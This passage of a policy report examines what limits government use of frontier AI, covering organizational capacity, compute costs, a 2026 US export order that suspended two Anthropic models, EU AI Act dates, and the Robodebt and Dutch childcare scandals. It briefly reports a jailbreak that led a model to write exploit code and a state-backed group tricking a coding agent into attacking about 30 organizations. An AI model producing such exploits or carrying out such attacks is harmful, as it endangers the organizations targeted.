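3. **Governments have too little of this ability for the work they want AI to do.** *Needs evidence.* Government departments are old and hierarchical, which Horowitz counts against them. But as the Yale reviewer observes, old organizations may have survived because they adapt well. A fair test would measure capacity before frontier models arrived, perhaps by an agency's record on earlier IT projects or the number of engineers on its staff, and then see which agencies used the models.

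4. **Inability explains the low use, rather than law or unwillingness.** *Needs evidence.* The dispute over terrorist groups shows how easily a researcher can mistake one for the other. Agencies that work under the same laws and the same orders to adopt AI, but differ in staff and systems, offer the best comparison. If they also differ in how much they want the technology, even that comparison will mislead.

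5. **More compute or better access would add little use.** *Needs evidence.* This is the binding-limit test, and the answer may change once an agency moves from assistants to agents.

6. **Organizational capacity improves more slowly than models get cheaper and easier to use.** *Needs evidence.* Without this premise the organizational limit might be real and still disappear within a few years. Cohen and Levinthal give a reason to expect it to persist, since organizations that know little learn slowly. On the other side, a model that can read undocumented code and write the missing interface removes some of the work for which agencies lacked engineers, though it cannot sign the security approval.

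## The view that compute and model access set the limit

The organizational view assumes that a government can obtain a frontier model at a price it can pay. On 12 June 2026 this stopped being true of two of the strongest models on sale. The US Department of Commerce sent their maker an order by letter, and the company switched them off for every customer that evening. The order lasted 18 days. Some analysts think most states should expect similar losses of access, because a few firms in two countries build the frontier models and own most of the chips that run them.

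This view makes separate claims about compute and access, which need different evidence. A government may want more inference than anyone will sell it at a reasonable price, or it may have the money but lose permission to use the model.

### What it costs to build at the frontier

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Woodward works on cyber security and Rogoyski on AI, both at the University of Surrey. They cite a Center for a New American Security index in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. All 50 of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, also come from these two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski call the two countries producer states and all others dependent states.

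Producing frontier models is expensive. A typical frontier cluster in 2026 has about 100,000 specialized chips, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put the training programme for one 2026 model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and report projections of one to three billion for late 2027. Some of these figures come from consultancy websites and are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The growth rate has a firmer basis in Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that pays for a leading run in 2026 would cover about a sixth of one in 2028.

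Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a developer could spend a few million dollars in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. A determined state can therefore build a model as good as last year's, but its adversaries may be using newer ones.

National programmes are small compared with the leading AI clusters. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, while one American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster needs. Building domestically doesn't always reduce dependence on other countries, since about 70% of the sovereign AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put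 $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for partnership.

Most governments can rent a model, so none of this shows that they use less AI because they cannot train one. Training costs matter here because they leave two governments with legal power over nearly all the suppliers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

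Since April, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had limited its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. It did so because the model was so good at finding software flaws. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organizations had it, including the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released two models that share one underlying system. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

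Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

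Commerce had acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters for chips bound for China, but never this broadly, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The letter departed from three of the department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely did not count as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also invoked a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

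Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The letter of 12 June was compulsory, and the department published neither the letter nor any criteria for it.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all were American. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited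 the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

The department ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, also reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the order cut off governments around the world over a capability already available in a model that anyone could download.

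| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody, though some early testers kept the older Preview |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organizations |
| 1 July | Anyone | The same US organizations, with others under negotiation |
| 10 September | Anyone | The EU's cybersecurity agency as well |

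### Which governments lost access, and what they did

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented case of model access limiting government use. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos 5 in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

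Losses elsewhere are harder to pin down. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that before the shutdown British researchers were studying the model, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, which quotes him, reports that the shutdown halted government projects worldwide but does not identify a public service that stopped. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few agencies could have built much on it. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products were still available for office work. Cyber defenders lost the most, because many had relied on Mythos since the spring.

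Governments reacted mostly with statements. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to a Euronews headline of 14 June. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said that failing to diversify would be a mistake. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis firm Palantir with a French supplier, and its German counterpart also changed vendors, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Palantir's software is not a frontier model, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to prepare such a switch in a fortnight, so the June order probably strengthened a decision already under way. In July the Commission published a plan that included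 formal arrangements for secure access to advanced models.

### Revocable access and the layered remedy

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that if attackers use frontier models in cyber conflict, defenders need them too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations, with the agent doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. But events in June showed that a producer state can withdraw a model within days, usually leaving customers no claim under their contracts. Attackers would still have near-frontier tools, because they can open commercial accounts under false pretences or download open weights. A state that lost access would therefore have to defend itself with weaker models than its attackers use.

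Proponents of this view expect allies to respond as they did to American control of GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because it could not fully trust any assurance from Washington.

The argument has gaps, several of which Woodward and Rogoyski concede. Much of the evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one vendor's account of how criminals and spies misused its product. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, and they think a poor state gets more protection from fixing those than from training models. The June episode was also a single case, which Washington partly reversed within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works.

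Since frontier training is out of reach, they propose that dependent states buy the parts of sovereignty they can afford:

| What the state buys | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on machines under its own control, running open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
| Legal control over data and the right to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
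| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the world market |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use models |

In addition to these purchases, proponents of this view would have governments use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Security-critical services should regularly practise switching to the reserve. Governments should also negotiate guarantees of notice, published criteria and exemptions for allies, as they do for energy supplies. A small state can share the cost of machines with its neighbours.

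The cost of the first item is plausible. A cluster of 100,000 chips for three to five billion dollars works out at $30,000–50,000 a chip, so $100 million would buy 2,000 to 3,300 chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on 64 or more chips. A mid-sized government can afford $100 million, which would pay for 30 to 50 of these 64-chip installations, before electricity and staff.

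Staffing is the harder part, because government agencies struggle to hire the engineers needed to run the machines, test each new model and rehearse the switch. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that dependent states most need the capacity to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can get. That capacity is largely organizational, so their remedy for uncertain access works only for states that already have some of it.

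### Kimi K3 as a fallback

How much a government loses by falling back on an open-weight model depends on the task. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize.

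In one test, models had to build working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a 32-step route through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole route once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts in an evaluation published in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for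 Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish one success from three, so the best open model in July was roughly level with the best closed model in the spring.

The evaluators ran the closed models with their safeguards turned off. An agency with an ordinary subscription gets a weaker service, because Fable 5 blocks many legitimate security requests and passes them to an older model. That agency may therefore lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the scores imply. The scores are a better guide to what a state loses if the US government leaves it off the access list for Mythos 5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which makes it equally useful to criminals and to defenders testing a network.

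Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in general have stayed at a few months. Epoch AI estimated a gap of about four months for the first half of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated about three months for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cyber security, Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in October 2026. An agency that takes two years to approve a tool for drafting benefit letters loses almost nothing by using a model three months behind. A six-month gap matters much more to a team trying to patch flaws before attackers with newer models find them.

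The fallback also has political risks. In July, amid reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a trade group wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies defending the models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves. No government can switch off a stored copy remotely, but the copy becomes outdated, and a state that lost access to new models would fall further behind each month.

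### Why inference runs short

A government can run short of inference capacity even if it keeps its access to a model. Developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so each new training run competes with paying users. Memory is often the tighter constraint, because the chips must hold the entire model and the intermediate results of every request in progress in fast memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes before it processes any requests, nearly three times as much as Kimi K2.6.

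Those memory chips are scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to a December 2026 report by the technology site Android Authority. Power supplies and cooling take years to build, and opposition to local data centres is growing. Among Americans, it rose 12 points in four months, according to an Annenberg survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

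Vendors respond to scarcity with quotas and extra charges. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use only half of their weekly allowance on it. After a week, it sold access to Fable 5 separately. An agency that had paid for a year of subscriptions in advance would have needed a new budget line to keep using the strongest model.

The price of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. Suppose a supplier charges a flat $2 per million tokens, an invented price, and the benefits agency from earlier still does 15,000 AI tasks on each of 250 working days a year.

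| Kind of use | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20,000 | 4 cents | $150,000 |
| Agent reading a claim | 200,000 | 40 cents | $1.5 million |
| Agent as hungry as a programming agent | 24 million | $48 | $180 million |

The last row uses the ratio of 1,200 to one that Bai and colleagues measured for programming, though claims work is unlikely to reach it. Lower token prices reduce the agency's bill only if they fall faster than the number of tokens per task rises. If the price halved while the agency moved from the assistant to the agent in the second row, its bill would still be five times higher.

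In the first two rows, compute is a small expense for an agency with 10,000 staff. Compute becomes the limit when AI agents work for hours on large bodies of text or code, as when a government rewrites old software or searches its networks for flaws. Companies' demand for that work is rising too, and they can pay more and commit earlier. Governments that must run everything on their own secure machines reach the limit sooner, and so does China, because American export controls keep it from buying the best chips.

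### Where unused capacity answers the argument, and where it doesn't

Most states use much less AI than they can already obtain. Over a third of the governments in the OECD's survey reported no use of generative AI for 2023 and 2024, when subscriptions were publicly available. The Los Angeles caseworkers who received a chatbot sent it one prompt a week. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization whose work Woodward and Rogoyski cite, concludes that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy available AI, and much less by failing to build their own. This objection is convincing for office assistance in countries with open access to American vendors, because more chips or firmer guarantees of access would not have made officials such as the Los Angeles caseworkers use their tools more.

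It is weaker for work that an agency wants to redesign around a model. Losing an assistant for 18 days is a nuisance, but an office that relies on AI agents to open and sort every claim would have to stop work or find staff who remembered the old procedure. Managers who fear a withdrawal have a reason to keep their use light, and surveys would record their caution as low adoption. There is little evidence that this already happens, since the documented reactions to the June withdrawal were mostly speeches and purchases of other software. Buying from a domestic supplier doesn't remove the risk, as the Pentagon found when it broke with Anthropic earlier in 2026.

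The reply also assumes that a state is allowed to buy. The Biden administration's AI diffusion framework of January 2025 sorted the world into 18 close allies with preferential access, arms-embargoed countries with almost none, and a large middle group with caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The legal authority behind it survived, and Lutnick used it in June 2026. Having a well-run ministry does not help an embargoed state get a licence, and open-weight models are the main way around the restrictions.

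Cyber defence outside the United States is the clearest case in which model access was the limiting factor. ENISA negotiated for Mythos 5 and waited three months for it. Spare capacity in ordinary office software could not fill the gap, because the task required abilities that weaker models lacked.

The UK's AI Security Institute had the same problem when testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. It needs access to the newest models, ideally before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American bodies did get it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get the next models from either company. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the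 institute would keep its early access, following what Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, describes as a White House hold. The institute already had staff, test networks and a record of published evaluations, but these couldn't make up for not having the model.

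## The view that law, consent and political choice set the limit

Many agencies, unlike the UK's AI Security Institute, have the model they need but don't use it for their most important work, such as deciding who receives a disability benefit. A third view holds that this is often deliberate. Public authorities have to give reasons for their decisions, hear appeals and keep the trust of people who cannot go to another provider. Whether or not officials are right to restrict AI for these reasons, extra engineers or chips would not make them use it more.

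### Cannot, will not and may not

An agency may lack the means to use a model, however much it wants to. ENISA, for example, could not use Mythos 5 for most of the summer of 2026.

A government may have the means to use a tool and still decide against it. In May 2019 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to ban the police and other city departments from using facial recognition. Police forces elsewhere in the United States were already using it, and San Francisco, a rich city near Silicon Valley, could easily have bought it.

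Law can bar a government from using AI even when it has the engineers and compute it needs. The first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One covers social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them worse in unrelated matters.

The categories overlap. San Francisco's supervisors do not allow the city's police to use facial recognition. Colorado's unemployment office had to settle for a small model because of its data-security requirement. An outsider who sees only that result cannot tell whether the requirement rested on a statute, which would make the limit legal, or whether managers were free to relax it, which would make the limit their choice.

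### A test of will

One rough test is whether a funded order to use AI removes the shortfall in use within months. If it does, the shortfall was mostly due to a lack of will. That is because a minister can change an agency's priorities in a day, but hiring engineers, replacing a case system or building a data centre takes years.

Suppose the invented benefits agency does 15,000 AI tasks a day while similar agencies do 55,000. The minister orders it to catch up and pays for the licences, and six months later it does 47,000. The increase of 32,000 is 80% of the original 40,000 shortfall, so most of the shortfall came from a lack of will. Causes that take longer to fix, such as old systems or legal restrictions, may explain the remaining 8,000.

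The test can mislead. If money came with the order, the money alone might have raised use. The agency would then have lacked funds rather than willingness, so it matters whether it had unspent budget before the order. An order that also suspends a security rule changes what the agency may do. Use might also have risen without the order because models improved, and a comparison with agencies that got no order would show by how much. A failed order is even harder to interpret, because staff who quietly ignore an instruction look much like staff who cannot carry it out, and a supplier may object to the intended use, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military terms.

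The test also measures how much an agency uses a tool but not how well. Australia showed the difference a decade ago with much simpler technology.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that Australia's federal government used to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period under review and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't give a sufficient answer, the government recorded a debt and collected it from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach 2026).

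In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system wrongly calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be years old, because the scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11.

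Before Robodebt, officials averaged incomes only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later found that the predicted savings depended on taking compliance officers out of most cases, according to passages reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. The letters gave no basis for the debt, so recipients could hardly challenge it, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*.

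If political will is the test of what a government can do, the department could have automated all along. Cabinet approved Australia's Robodebt scheme as a 2015–16 budget measure, and it was running by about July 2015, but it was unlawful. The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to the debts.

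Australia's Robodebt scheme continued until November 2019, the month a class action began, although tribunals had repeatedly rejected its use of income averaging and government lawyers had advised that the method was unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts and promised refunds. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge who approved a first settlement of A$112 million thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, reports that the Royal Commission later found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that one official misled another department while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet and that another misled the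 Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

In June 2026 Beach replaced the first settlement with one that includes A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,500 after the litigation funder's share. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government was never owed.

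Robodebt counts against the claim that law limits what governments automate. The scheme was unlawful from the first day, but it ran for more than four years because the bodies that should have enforced the law, including the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator, did not stop it. During that period, ministers' desire for the savings had more influence than the statute.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

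The Dutch tax office also tried to recover benefits, but it used software mainly to choose whom to investigate. A risk-scoring model trained on past cases flagged applications for officials to check. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality and officials received no explanation of the scores. Dutch News' *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’* (2022) reports that dual nationals apparently faced extra scrutiny and that the tax minister admitted institutional racism in the office.

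Between 2004 and 2019 officials stopped parents' benefits and demanded back everything the parents had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, as Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports. Keeping humans in the process therefore did not protect families, because officials applied a ruthless rule and could not see why the model had picked out a family.

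By the application deadline, 68,376 people had come forward as possible victims, and the finance ministry had recognized 33,335 of them by January 2024, according to Dutch News (2024). By October it had recognized almost 38,000. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, although that count does not show how many they would have removed anyway.

The broadcaster RTL exposed the affair in 2018, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Recognized victims are entitled to at least €30,000 each. The state also cancelled or took over €887 million of parents' debts, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). The repair is still unfinished. Early in 2026 thousands of parents received letters demanding repayment, with interest, of debts that the tax office had frozen in 2021, according to Dutch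 News' *Families in tax office scandal "shocked" by repayment demands* (2026). In June NL Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the state had wrongly compensated some 20,000 parents. The ministry said it had assumed its records of letters were incomplete and chosen to believe parents who said they never received one.

### Duties that slow high-stakes uses

Neither system used a frontier model. Robodebt did arithmetic using fixed rules that people had written, and the Dutch model scored one kind of application. A frontier model might have avoided Robodebt's particular mistake, since it can read a payslip and notice that a job ended in June. But AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that systems built from data, including large language models, behave less predictably than hand-programmed ones. The two scandals are weak evidence of how often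 a frontier model would be wrong, but better evidence of what happens when a state acts against hundreds of thousands of people on automated findings that no one has yet properly checked.

Most of the duties that slow such uses are older than AI. A state needs a legal basis for a debt before it demands payment, a principle the Federal Court called fundamental in 2021. It has to tell people enough about a decision for them to contest it, and someone with the power to change the decision has to hear the appeal. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes how the Royal Commission recommended adapting these duties to automation, with a clear path to review, a plain-language notice that an agency uses automated decisions, and publication of the business rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny.

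That last recommendation suits a formula better than a frontier model, which has no list of rules to publish. The model can write a reason for refusing a claim, but that reason may not be what produced the refusal. An agency can meet its duties by having the model gather evidence and an official make the decision, provided the official has time to disagree. This saves less labour than automating the whole task.

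The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems used in employment, education and law enforcement, and those with which public authorities grant, refuse or reclaim benefits. Before using one, an authority has to assess its effects on fundamental rights, according to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, and the current dates are:

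| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in use |

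The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, so they had no legal force in the years when European agencies were using little generative AI, though some agencies may have held back in anticipation. The new dates could encourage earlier adoption. An authority that installs a benefits system before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, 32 months longer than one that installs it afterwards, unless the system's design changes significantly. That exception could matter for frontier models because vendors replace them often.

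The amending law attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. An agency that wanted to comply in 2026 would have lacked the standards it needed. In that respect, a legal limit became an organizational one because of the regulator's delays.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

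Suppose such duties reserved 40% of the invented agency's tasks for officials working without AI. If all 10,000 staff used AI for the other 60% of their 20 daily tasks, they would do 120,000 AI tasks a day, eight times the current 15,000. The law would keep AI out of some of the agency's most consequential work, but it would not be the binding limit on total use.

### Public trust

Agencies also depend on consent. Claimants who distrust an authority may withhold information or avoid contact with it, and voters may vote against the government that runs it. The 2024 Dutch report concluded that a government "that does not see people loses trust".

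Polls on trust in government and AI mostly ask about regulation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of just over half of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while Americans were almost evenly split. Those answers do not show whether people would accept the government using a model to help decide their own claims, since someone could trust the state to police AI companies but not to use AI to decide their case. Ministers who cite public opinion as a reason for caution are therefore often guessing, as are those who assume that people would welcome faster decisions.

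### Is caution a form of poor organization?

Lewis counts excessive risk management among the main organizational barriers, and US technologists who work with federal agencies often complain of risk aversion. On this account, the caution that the third view presents as a principle is a symptom of poor organization. A well-run agency can tell a tool that shortens memos from one that cuts off benefits and approves the memo tool quickly, while a badly run agency puts both through the same two-year review and presents the delay as responsible. Xavier adds that where nobody is clearly responsible for judging risk, adoption tends to swing between underuse and uncontrolled experimentation, so the same weakness can produce both timid and reckless agencies. Delay also harms people, since a claimant who waits 60 days for a decision goes without money during that time.

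Defenders of caution reply that being cautious is part of a public administration's job. A company that overcharges its customers loses some of them, but a benefit claimant cannot move to another welfare office. The state can also take money from people's bank accounts, and many of those people lack the means to fight back. An error in an automated rule affects everyone it covers on the same day, rather than only one official's cases. The officials who argued against income averaging were right, though they would have looked risk-averse to a minister in 2015. A government that depends on a few companies' models may also become reluctant to regulate those companies.

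The reply is convincing for decisions that take something away from people, but it does not justify slow approval of spelling tools. Agencies' own records can help show whether delays are deliberate or the result of poor organization. An agency that approves low-stakes tools within weeks but has staff make any decision to refuse benefits is being cautious by choice. The problem is organizational if the agency takes as long to approve a spelling tool as it does a tool for refusing benefits.

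Rules that require caution also last only as long as governments respect them. Australia's government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted from the Robodebt Royal Commission, but on automated decisions it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

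## Does use follow when access is cheap? The US civilian agencies

In 2025 the US administration wanted its agencies to use more AI and removed most of the cost. From August, a federal agency could get ChatGPT for its whole staff for one dollar, and by the end of September it could get rival models from Anthropic, Google and xAI for the same price or less. The civilian agencies, meaning those outside the military and the intelligence services, could buy the same products at the same prices, under the same president and mostly the same rules. If cost had been holding them back, use should have risen everywhere. If use instead rose in some agencies and barely moved in others, the cause probably lies inside the agencies.

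US civilian agencies can get frontier AI products cheaply, so they are close to a test of the view that organizational capacity limits government use. The test is flawed because public figures on who uses these products are limited, and the figures that compare agencies mostly measure something else.

### A dollar for a whole agency

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, runs a programme called OneGov. Each agency used to negotiate its own purchases of commercial software through resellers. Under OneGov, GSA agrees one price with the software maker, and every agency can order at that price. GSA (2025) announced the OpenAI deal on 6 August 2025. Six days later Anthropic offered Claude for a dollar, and in September Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant at no cost, according to GovCIO Media's *GSA’s OneGov Strategy Simplifies AI Buying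 for Agencies*. GSA also launched USAi, a free platform where staff could try several companies' models in one secure environment.

Current prices come from GSA's price list, GSA's *Buy SI*, as it stood on 25 November 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term GSA now uses in place of AI.)

| Product | First price under OneGov | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
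| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Same, until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | Same, until March 2027 |
| USAi (GSA) | Free | Platform fee plus the cost of usage |

Before the deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, compared with a dollar under the deal. But a federal technical employee at the GS-12 grade earns about $100,000, so the old price added only roughly a fifth of 1% to the cost of employing one. Few agencies can have gone without a useful assistant because of the price alone. The deals probably helped more by sparing each agency a separate purchase. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's contracting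 arm, said in September 2026 that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition.

GSA has released few take-up figures. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that in May 2026 GSA's director of IT products, Birgit Smeltzer, counted more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI tools, giving about 3.4 million people access. That is more people than the civilian government employs, so the total probably includes the armed forces. OpenAI reported over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. Even if all of them were federal, they would be less than a third of the people with access to at least one tool, and OpenAI may count someone who logs in once a month as a user.

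GSA's reported savings are also a poor sign of use. GSA (2026) credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving access to roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 saved per employee, twice the old price of a ChatGPT licence, and GSA's announcement does not explain the calculation. A discount saves money only on licences that an agency would otherwise have bought, and agencies would probably not have bought one for every employee at full price.

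### From a flat fee to a meter

The first deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI replaced its $1 fee with half-price tokens for 27 months, with no minimum order. Anthropic extended the old terms for a month and then agreed to a 40% discount on tokens (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its 47-cent price twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). In August, Smeltzer warned that prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop 2026, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*).

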